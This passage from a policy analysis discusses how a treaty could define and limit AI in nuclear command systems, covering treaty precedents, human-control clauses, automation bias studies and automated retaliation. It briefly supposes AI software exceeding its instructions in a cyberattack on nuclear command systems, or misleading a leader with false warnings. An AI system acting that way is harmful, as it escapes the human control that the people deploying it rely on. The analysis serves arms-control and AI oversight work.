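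A ministry could also easily relabel a system, for example by calling its classifier "signal processing". It could even train a neural network and then convert it into a long table of fixed rules that gives nearly the same answers.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by describing AI as a general purpose technology whose military consequences depend more on organisations than on the capabilities of any one model. A language model that is harmless in a supply office could be dangerous in a warning centre. Perry World House thinks armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies develop it, so people overstate the more familiar objection that any definition of AI will soon be out of date.

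The type of technology still matters once the agreement covers a system. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest red lines for both the extent and the type of AI in nuclear systems. Coverage shouldn't depend on whether a system uses machine learning, but a treaty could reasonably impose extra duties on systems that do, because they have faults that older software lacks, such as outputs that nobody can explain.

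### Drawing the line by function

Under a function test, the treaty would list functions, such as early warning, target planning and transmitting launch orders, and cover any software that performs them, whatever method it uses. The radar classifier, the planning software and the retaliation system would all be covered, and a state could not exempt them by rewriting the code.

The agreement would have to list the specific functions it covers, because states define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term mainly for the software and applications in its command-and-control systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure used for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. If a treaty only used the term "NC3", the United States might have to include its warning satellites while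 China could exclude its own.

Even a good list would miss some important systems. A language model installed in a nuclear command post would plainly count as decision support. But if the same model belonged to an intelligence agency that briefs the president on everything from trade to terrorism, the agency could call it office software with some justification. Shanahan worries most about this route into nuclear decisions. The satellite's owner could likewise truthfully describe it as conventional. Governments would have an incentive to label as many systems as they could "conventional", "administrative" or "training".

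Poseidon's steering is also not covered, because it delivers the weapon after the command system's role has ended. Negotiators could add delivery to the list, but every ballistic missile also steers itself, so they would have to explain why a drone's navigation needs limits and a missile's does not.

### Drawing the line by effect

An effect test handles the language model and the satellite better. It covers the language model, regardless of which agency owns the software, because a summary that reaches a president considering a nuclear response can change the decision. It covers the satellite as soon as nuclear commanders use its data. It also covers target-planning software, because that software influences which options the leader sees.

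Read literally, a definition that covers systems that change someone's nuclear decision would leave out a fully automatic retaliation system, because no person makes the decision. The treaty would have to cover systems that "change or replace" a nuclear decision. It should also cover systems that change who makes the decision, as Perimeter does when it passes launch authority to a bunker crew.

The larger problem is that an effect test has no clear limit. Weather forecasts, translation tools and commercial satellite images can all influence a leader in a crisis. As Shanahan points out, many ordinary military networks also feed into NC3, and Su and colleagues add that some of the contractors who supply nuclear forces will probably adopt AI too. No government could list all of this software, let alone limit it. A reasonable treaty would cover a system if a state designed it to inform nuclear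 commanders or their advisers, or used it for that routinely rather than once.

Governments would probably try to escape an effect test by calling their software advisory. They could argue that the software cannot change anything by itself because an analyst checks every summary. Automation bias makes this argument weak, and the treaty should state that human review does not exempt a system.

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is still hard to classify. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the drone must steer itself for long stretches. If Russia launches it at a fixed target, the decision to use a nuclear weapon has already been made, and the software only steers. But if Russia sent it on patrol before deciding to attack, and the software could then choose when to attack or which city to hit, software would be making part of the nuclear decision.

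A separate rule might work better for unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) proposes banning them gradually. China and the United States would first promise not to deploy them in places such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other states about a global ban, and eventually discuss a treaty. Applying such a ban would not require reading a drone's code, but its drafters would have to distinguish unmanned platforms from cruise missiles, which also have no crew. The early steps would not cover Russia's Poseidon drone unless Russia joined.

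| System | Technology test (machine learning only) | Function test (listed jobs in NC3) | Effect test (changes or replaces a nuclear decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Language model for a leader | Inside | Inside only if it belongs to nuclear command | Inside |
| Target-planning software | Depends on the method | Inside | Inside |
| Automatic retaliation system | Outside if it follows fixed rules | Inside | Inside |
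| Poseidon's steering | Depends on the method | Outside, unless the list includes delivery | Outside, unless it can choose when or what to attack |
| Dual-use warning satellite | Depends on how it processes data | Open to dispute | Inside once nuclear commanders use its data |

Combining the tests can improve or weaken a definition. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on weapons that are both autonomous and use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Requiring both conditions is sensible for a paper about the new risks of AI, but in a nuclear treaty it would exclude a rule-based retaliation system, which fails the technology test. It would be safer to cover any system that meets either the function test or the effect test.

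### Definition by purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Other negotiators have had to regulate dangerous things that also have many harmless uses. Armies have killed soldiers with chlorine, for example, but waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A treaty would need to cover chlorine's use as a weapon without banning the chemical itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this through the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons unless they are intended for purposes the convention allows and their types and quantities fit those purposes. A factory with far more of a chemical than its products need cannot rely on the exception.

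The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, do not limit the definition. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts, whether or not it is on a list. The definition therefore covers poisons that nobody had invented in 1993. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, according to the U.S. government's summary in *CWC Article by Article*.

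An AI agreement could borrow this structure. It would cover all software used by a state's armed forces and intelligence services, except software the state intends for purposes other than informing, making or carrying out nuclear decisions. To qualify for the exception, the software's data, connections and users would also have to fit the stated purpose. If a ministry said a language model was for logistics, but the model received missile-warning data and sent its reports to the nuclear command, the agreement would cover it whatever the ministry said about its intentions.

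The analogy is weaker for quantities. Chemical inspectors can weigh what they find, and a large stock is hard to hide or explain away, but software has no comparable quantity. A state can copy a model in minutes and change its purpose by connecting it to a new source of data, so a system outside the agreement could fall within it a day later without any visible change.

### Definition by behaviour: "tested in an ABM mode"

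The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It didn't limit defences against aircraft, and each country worried that the other would quietly upgrade these to shoot down missiles.

National Academies Press' *SALT I ABM Treaty* defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The treaty covers an interceptor if a state built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it is of a type "tested in an ABM mode". A state therefore could not keep a missile outside the treaty just by calling it an anti-aircraft missile.

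The treaty did not define such a test, and the two governments took until 1978 to agree on the details in the *Agreed Statement* of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body in which they discussed compliance. For example, a radar counted as tested if it had tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, even if the interceptor missed. A missile merely crossing the radar's field of view during its normal work was not enough. Practice targets that flew like strategic missiles counted as strategic missiles. The two governments would settle ambiguous cases in the Commission.

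The statement exempted radars used for early warning, tracking objects in space and taking measurements at weapons tests. The last exemption could have become a loophole, since a powerful radar might have passed as a measuring instrument. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) therefore recorded a further understanding that the most powerful phased-array measuring radars could be located only at agreed test ranges. The two sides also promised not to test air defences and ABM components at the same time at the same range.

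An AI agreement could use a similar concept, perhaps "used in a nuclear mode". Software would meet this definition once a state had used it, in service or in an exercise, to produce a warning, a list of options or an order for nuclear forces. Simulated attack data would count as real data, like the practice targets of 1978. An ordinary commercial language model would be covered after its first nuclear exercise, even if its developer had never considered nuclear uses.

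A definition based on behaviour would settle many arguments about intention, but other states cannot observe an exercise inside a command post from a distance, as they can a missile test. Used alone, it would also miss software that a state kept ready for a crisis but had never tried. The general purpose criterion would cover that software from the start, which is a good reason to use both.

The ABM Treaty's later history is less encouraging. In the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit such defences, but some of the new interceptors might also have worked against strategic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* says the treaty had no precise line between the two kinds of defence. In 1997 the United States and Russia tried to draw one based on speed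 and range. Systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second were allowed if they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to the same test limits and could not be based in space, but each country would decide for itself whether these systems complied with the treaty.

Even with missiles, whose speed both sides could measure, the negotiators left the most capable systems partly to national judgement. The agreements never came into force. An AI treaty would have no obvious equivalent of the threshold of 3 kilometres per second, because no single number separates software that informs a decision from software that effectively makes it. The treaty would need a standing body to settle disputed cases from the first year.

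A workable article could list functions and name the known systems under each. The general purpose criterion would then cover anything not listed, and evidence of nuclear use or testing would settle disputes about purpose.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Russia would probably object to parts of this design. In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, it set five conditions for a working definition. The definition should describe the types of systems it covers and how states use them, allow for future developments, and make sense to engineers, soldiers and lawyers. It should not hold back technological progress or peaceful research, and it should not define systems "through functions only". The last condition would rule out a test based only on function, but perhaps not a mixed one.

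The submission also opposes putting existing highly automated systems into a special category for immediate restrictions. It covers military AI in general and doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but if Russia took the same position in nuclear talks, that would clearly help keep Perimeter free of such restrictions.

A government can exclude many systems from an agreement by defining the terms narrowly. In 2024 Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Hardly any system would meet this definition. Perimeter would be excluded because it has a crew, and Poseidon because a person has to launch it.

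In its 2025 submission, Russia also rejected "meaningful human control" and similar terms, including "explainability", as legally undefined, and said they only politicise the discussion. Russia accepts human control in principle, and wants a human operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. But it would let each state choose the form of control, and its list of acceptable methods includes reliability, testing, limits on targets and even supervision of the production process.

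The disagreement is therefore about substance as well as vocabulary. On Russia's terms, a government could claim human control because it had built a reliable machine, or because a second machine could switch off the first. Most people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" want to exclude both cases.

Russia is right that the phrase has no settled legal meaning. However, Russia's 2024 submission relies on proportionality, a principle that is also imprecise and that lawyers have had to work out through many cases.

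Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, would rather define "meaningful human control" than drop the phrase. In September 2026, he and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published proposals for US–China cooperation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang called for a shared definition so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

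This is a realistic worry, because the two countries start from different ideas about the human role. In his May brief, Jiang says human control is meant to prevent unauthorised decisions by "other people or machines" and so protect the national leadership's absolute control. A system that misled a leader with a false warning would not obviously violate that principle, because the leader would still have made an authorised decision. Su and colleagues write that American policy on autonomous weapons tends to avoid the word "control" and calls instead for appropriate levels of human judgment. A false warning is a more obvious problem under that standard, because the person would be basing their judgment on false information.

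American and Chinese experts have already found shared definitions difficult. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on military AI since 2019, and according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the two teams decided to write parallel glossaries. The first terms included "autonomy and automation" and "human-machine interaction". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams preferred to set out and compare what each side meant rather than look for a lowest common denominator.

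That is useful for avoiding misunderstandings, but a treaty cannot have two definitions of the same duty. In the May brief, Jiang calls for something in between, official talks in which each side explains how it defines human control and what it does to maintain it. These talks could begin before anyone agrees on a common text. If Russia joined later and still rejected the phrase, drafters could leave it out and name the specific actions a person must take.

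### Civilian reactors and fuel plants

The agreement should not cover AI in civilian reactors and fuel plants. Software that adjusts a coolant pump or predicts when a valve will fail has no influence on whether a leader uses nuclear weapons. Including it would extend the agreement to dozens of countries that have nuclear power but no nuclear weapons, and to their companies' trade secrets. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* sets a precedent by explicitly excluding AI in the civilian domain.

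Su and colleagues note that retired Indian officers have discussed the escalatory effects of AI in nuclear power facilities as well as in weapons systems. A software fault might cause a reactor accident, which could look like sabotage during a war. Neighbouring states therefore have good reason to tell each other quickly about accidents, but they don't need to treat power stations as part of a nuclear command system.

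The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has rules for civilian nuclear plants, but none of them governs the software that nuclear forces use. Its safeguards agreements are legally binding and allow inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These agreements deal with the material, regardless of what software the operator runs, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The agency's safety standards and security guidance cover digital control systems and computer security, but they are mostly recommendations that national regulators can adopt or ignore.

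The agreement should exclude civilian software based on what it does, not where it runs. Otherwise a state could put missile-warning software in a power company's data centre and call it civilian.

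## The clause on human control over nuclear use

The central article of an agreement would reserve certain nuclear decisions and actions for people. Governments have already written two versions of it. The narrow version, from the statement by Biden and Xi, keeps humans in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wide version, from the American, British and French working paper of 2022, requires human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. China's account of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), says more vaguely that "AI must be kept under human control". That wording would be of little use in a treaty because it doesn't specify any decision or system.

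### A missile warning, minute by minute

The two main versions of the clause differ widely, as an example shows. Suppose a satellite detects missiles leaving an enemy's silos, with warheads due to land 28 minutes later. The country under attack keeps many of its own missiles in silos and plans to fire them before the warheads arrive, which is called launch on warning. The times are invented but fit the usual estimates.

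| Minute | Step | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A classifier examines the satellite data and reports 40 missiles | Machine alone | A person takes part, for example by checking the image |
| 2 | Tracking software predicts that the warheads will hit missile silos | Machine alone | A person takes part if the state considers the prediction critical |
| 4 | The warning centre declares an attack | Machine alone | A person takes part |
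| 8 | A language model drafts a briefing on the enemy's intentions, and planning software ranks the responses | Machine alone | A person takes part if the state considers these steps critical |
| 12 | Radars detect the warheads | Machine alone | A person takes part |
| 16 | The president chooses a response | The president decides | The president decides |
| 17 | The command system encodes the order and sends it | Machine alone | A person takes part |
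| 21 | The missiles leave their silos | Machine alone | A person takes part |

Under the narrow version, the president could be the only person who does anything in those 21 minutes. By minute 16, software has concluded that an attack is under way, inferred what the enemy wants and selected the response it rates best. The president can still refuse, but everything he or she knows about the attack has come from machines, and nobody else was assigned to check it. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports a similar point that Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made to the New York Times in November 2026. He said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch.

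The wide version puts people back into the early steps but barely specifies what they must do there. An officer at minute 0 who sees only the classifier's alert can pass it on or suppress it, but has no basis for choosing. To disagree with the classifier, the officer would need the original image, enough time to look at it and permission to say that it shows something else.

Neither the narrow nor the wide version of the clause limits how fast a nuclear decision can be made. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences, who wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process to 90 seconds or less. They were expressing a worry about the future, not describing a known American plan. A 90-second process would satisfy the narrow version as long as the president gave final approval, and it might satisfy the wide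 one if an officer clicked "confirm" at every step.

The wide version could also forbid too much. If software notices that a launch order is corrupt, for instance because its codes don't match, it should be able to block the order without waiting for an officer. The United States' 2026 national report promises a human in the loop for decisions both to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use, which might prevent such a block. A better clause would let machines stop a launch but never start one. Kimball (2026), the Arms Control Association's director, proposed something close to this in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to the Rome assembly that called for automatic "tripwires" in command systems to block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Governments would probably insist on a way to override such a block, since an enemy who could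 trigger it could stop them from using their weapons.

### Section 1638

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 covers a different part of the example, from minute 17 onwards. The provision, quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, calls for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision.

The word "positive" is worth copying because it would rule out a system with only a human on the loop. An officer who merely fails to cancel an automatic order has not taken a positive action. The wide version, which requires only "control and involvement", could allow such a system.

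A treaty that combined the narrow version with section 1638 would cover everything from the president's decision to the launch, but not the first 16 minutes, when the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose.

None of these texts covers what a state's AI does to the other side's warning systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications. In the missile example, such an attack could blank a radar screen at minute 12. The victim might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered the attack or a program had exceeded its instructions, as The Straits Times explains.

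### Does the person in the loop really decide?

Both versions of the clause assume that people will sometimes disagree with the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on when they do, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China included only city dwellers.

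Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

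Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but that figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them and they had no reason to switch. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted them about half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the advice agreed with them, people switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

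Respondents' background in AI also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn measured it by combining what respondents knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

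People who had done badly in practice were also more willing to follow the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. This is worrying for nuclear warning because no duty officer has practised on a real nuclear attack, so even an experienced officer may feel like a beginner when one appears on the screen.

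The experiment is only indirect evidence about nuclear officers. Identifying an aircraft in a survey carries no consequences, and earlier research suggests that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because fairly junior personnel do this work, but those personnel have months of training that the respondents lacked. Switching answers after receiving advice also isn't necessarily automation bias, since following correct advice is sensible. The study shows that a human in the loop sometimes overrules the machine but often doesn't, and that this depends on things a treaty could influence, such as training and what the person sees first.

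### Duties that would give the clause content

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists several duties that go beyond a general promise. It grew out of three years of meetings between experts from the five nuclear-weapon states. The duties below come from the framework and from the wider debate. The burden varies greatly from duty to duty and would be heaviest for a state that relies on launch on warning.

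The most basic duty is to have a person actively authorise every launch order. The authorisation would have to come after the warning and apply to that particular order. Otherwise a leader could switch on an automatic system in peacetime and claim to have authorised whatever it did later. For a state that launches on warning, this duty adds a delay of a few seconds, because the example leaves time for a president to decide and for crews to act. It is a greater burden for a state that fears a first strike will leave nobody alive to give the order.

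The clause would also require two independent types of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone could order a launch in response. Satellites and radars, for example, work so differently that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The two reports would have to stay separate until a person had seen both, because a single error in an AI model that merged them could corrupt both.

In the example, this duty would delay a confirmed warning from minute 4 to minute 12, when the warheads come within range of the radars. An attacker who knew the rule might also destroy or jam the radars to prevent confirmation. States would therefore want an exception for lost radars, but a radar can also fail by accident during a false alarm. India, Pakistan or North Korea might have to build much of a second warning network before they could comply.

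States could also promise to keep one warning path without AI. The Future of Life Institute asks for a second source of input wherever a state uses AI to detect threats. The path without AI could use older, rule-based software and analysts who look at the sensor data directly. It would protect against errors specific to machine learning, while the rule on sensors protects against a faulty satellite or radar.

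This would cost money, and the state would have to keep training people on a system that many of them will consider obsolete. It would also add delay whenever the older system is slower. The hardest case is when the AI reports an attack and the older system detects nothing. If the state treats the warning as unconfirmed, it gives up much of the benefit that McGuire and others expect from AI, such as detecting missiles that older software would miss. But if the state is free to accept the AI's warning anyway, the older system offers no protection against a false alarm. For a clause meant to prevent accidental war, treating the warning as unconfirmed is the better rule, even though it makes launch on warning less dependable.

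A minimum time for deliberation would be the most demanding duty. If the agreement required at least ten minutes between a confirmed warning and an order, the president in the example, who receives confirmation at minute 12, could give the order at minute 22. Sending the order and launching takes another five minutes, so the missiles would leave at minute 27, one minute before the warheads land. A 15-minute minimum would make launch on warning impossible. The ten-minute minimum would also make it impossible if the attack came from a nearby submarine and the warheads landed after 12 minutes. Pakistan had only a few seconds to judge an incoming Indian missile in 2025, which is too short for any useful minimum.

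States might be more likely to accept a milder rule. The Future of Life Institute points out that faster analysis can give leaders more time to think, but the advantage disappears if both sides use it to act sooner. States could promise to use any time AI saves in detection and analysis to give the leader longer to decide, and not to launch earlier. A launch-on-warning state could still launch as quickly as it can today. It would give up only the chance to become faster, which the Chinese researchers fear the United States will do.

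The aircraft experiment suggests that a short training course could do harm, even though training seems easy by comparison. People with a little background in AI followed its advice more often than people with none. The experiment compared different people and did not train anyone, so it is only weak evidence about the effects of training. Still, the agreement should probably require training on specific failures of the system in use, including exercises in which the AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's output, as participants did in the experiment.

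An officer who has learned to challenge the system will sometimes challenge a correct warning, and the resulting delay is a drawback for a state that launches on warning. Training also has limits. Shanahan calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation captures the complexity of a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

The last duty is not to automate retaliation. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI for this purpose "highly risky" and says that states should avoid it. By accepting this duty, a state that launches on warning would lose its insurance against a strike that kills its leaders before they can respond. Some states may need this insurance more than others. The introduction to ChinaTalk's discussion with McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, another former American arms control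 official, says that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does".

A serious argument against the ban is that leaders have less reason to launch at minute 16 if they are confident that retaliation will follow whatever happens, because they can wait to see whether a warning is real. Perimeter may have helped in this way, but it relied on a crew to take the last step. A ban that applied only when no person gives the order would allow that arrangement and still forbid a machine that launches by itself.

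All these drawbacks would shrink if states gave up launch on warning. A state that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards can wait for radar data, compare two warning paths and let its leader think for an hour. Partly for this reason, Kimball and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* both call for nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. But a state that waits needs weapons that will survive the attack, and those are expensive. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Some of its military researchers already doubt that its arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI, so they are unlikely to welcome a rule that makes their government wait.

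### Why a state might want to automate

A leader might gain something by giving up control over nuclear weapons, although sceptics in this debate rely on the seemingly obvious assumption that no leader would do so. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has an advantage, because the other driver then knows who will have to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear threats in the 1960s. Carrying out such a threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. A computer that launches automatically could make the threat more believable, because no person would have to decide to carry it out.

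In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether this works on people. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, with 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. All three used the same scenario, in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

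Respondents first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. In one variant of this threat he keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each citizen saw one variant, while the MPs saw both in random order. After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

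In the first group of citizens, the automated threat was clearly more effective than the one Putin controlled. Citizens put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher under the automated threat, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent under the other threat. The statement that a computer would make the final decision may have contributed to this difference. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed it in the second study, citizens still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

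The MPs' results were almost the reverse. Automation made the threat no more credible to them, as they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both kinds of threat. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations, neither of which the study tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred not to risk it. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if they could point to an automatic launch system.

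In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the results more boldly, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility is true of the citizens but not of the MPs, who are closer to the people a Russian leader would need to frighten. The evidence supports only the conclusion that automation might give a nuclear threat a small extra effect on politicians in a country that must decide whether to fight.

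Even a small effect matters for the treaty because it gives a reckless leader a reason to break the clause openly. A state that wanted to use an automatic system for blackmail would have to announce it, since a secret system frightens nobody. Announcing it may do the state little political harm. In the first study, an explicit nuclear threat raised support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament, but automating the threat did not make either effect significantly larger.

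If the benefit of automating nuclear forces comes from what the other side believes, a state could gain it by falsely claiming to have automated its forces while keeping them under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test this. Their respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would rarely be so sure. The researchers acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat.

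Pretending to have automated nuclear launch would be safer for a state than actually automating it, but could still cause a disaster. The other side might respond by planning to destroy the supposed system first, or by actually automating its own forces. The clause should therefore forbid states both to automate nuclear launch and to claim or threaten that they have done so. An honest state would give up nothing by accepting the ban on such claims, and other parties could detect violations from a state's own statements.

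### Looking beyond the loop

Some experts think the discussion gives too much attention to the human's place in the decision. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security, because false data can pass through a complex system and mislead the people in it. They would set a ceiling on the annual risk of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million, and let each state decide how to stay under it.

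The idea comes from civilian reactor safety. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. After the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they increasingly asked how likely an accident was. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation.

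Engineers estimate such small risks by drawing an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI warning system reports a non-existent attack once in ten years. A backup system fails to correct the error 1 time in 100, the officers on duty fail to notice it 1 time in 20, and the leader orders a launch 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2 million per year, which is five times the proposed ceiling. If automation bias makes the officers miss the error half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, although a human is in the loop in both cases.

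The method's main strength is that it shows how much protection a particular officer provides and whether the state would do better to improve the backup, retrain the officers or remove the AI. It also applies to any technology, so it avoids much of the argument about what counts as AI.

The method's weak point is its numbers, because nobody knows how often a leader would launch on a false warning, and a state could choose whatever figure put it under the ceiling. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if each safeguard fails independently, which is not the case if the officers and the backup system rely on the same faulty data. Saltini and Pan admit that the method struggles with human and organisational failures, and that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify or decide that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile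 because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

If a treaty limited only the total risk, a government could argue that its software makes fewer mistakes than its officers and remove them from the process. Civilian regulators have kept some fixed requirements alongside their risk targets, and a nuclear treaty should do the same. It could require a human act for every launch, whatever the calculated risk, while national reviews use event trees to assess the rest of the system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for reviews of this general kind, updated for AI, in every country with nuclear weapons.

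The Firebreaks project is trying to work out what the other requirements should be. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network run it with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners consider the human-in-the-loop principle and the policy in section 1638 necessary, but think they cannprevent every kind of accident. They plan to write a menu of specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises based on American nuclear operations, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the measures would work there. The last step may be the hardest, because a measure designed for a country with many submarines at sea may look very different to a country that expects to lose its leaders in the first strike.

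Kimball's speech describes some possible measures. He would physically disconnect AI used in early warning from launch authority, so that no software fault could turn a warning into a launch. The Future of Life Institute recommends the same separation. Kimball would also keep AI out of choosing targets for nuclear war plans, and out of "adaptive" targeting, where software proposes new targets during a war. In the missile example, this would remove the planning software at minute 8. The president would then choose from plans people had written in peacetime. These might suit the actual attack less well, but they would at least be familiar to the officers explaining them.

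The Arms Control Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, published two features on the subject in November 2026. *AI and Nuclear Command* argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". The other, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, has almost the same title as the Firebreaks project.

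## Limits on the expansion of AI in nuclear forces

The clause on human control would not restrict most uses of AI. A state could keep an officer at every step it considers critical and still put AI into its warning satellites, planning software, radio links and maintenance depots. It could also give the same systems to an ally. AI can therefore expand to more functions within one state's nuclear forces or to the nuclear forces of more states.

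An agreement could limit the expansion of AI in nuclear forces by listing forbidden functions, freezing present uses, banning new types of system, capping the number of systems, or banning their transfer. The sample clauses below are illustrations, and no government has proposed them.

### Forbidden functions and the ban on blinding lasers

> No party shall use software to order the launch of a nuclear weapon, to raise the alert level of its nuclear forces, or to pass launch authority from one person to another.

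A list like this can be short because everything not on it stays legal. Armed forces could still use AI for predictive maintenance and operational planning, where *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) predicts it will make nuclear forces more efficient. Most nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting the first item, since they say that people will make the decision anyway. Russia would probably want the last item removed, because it would forbid Perimeter from handing authority to a bunker crew.

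The closest precedent is the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which forbids lasers made to blind people permanently. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, so negotiators had to ban one use of the technology without restricting the others.

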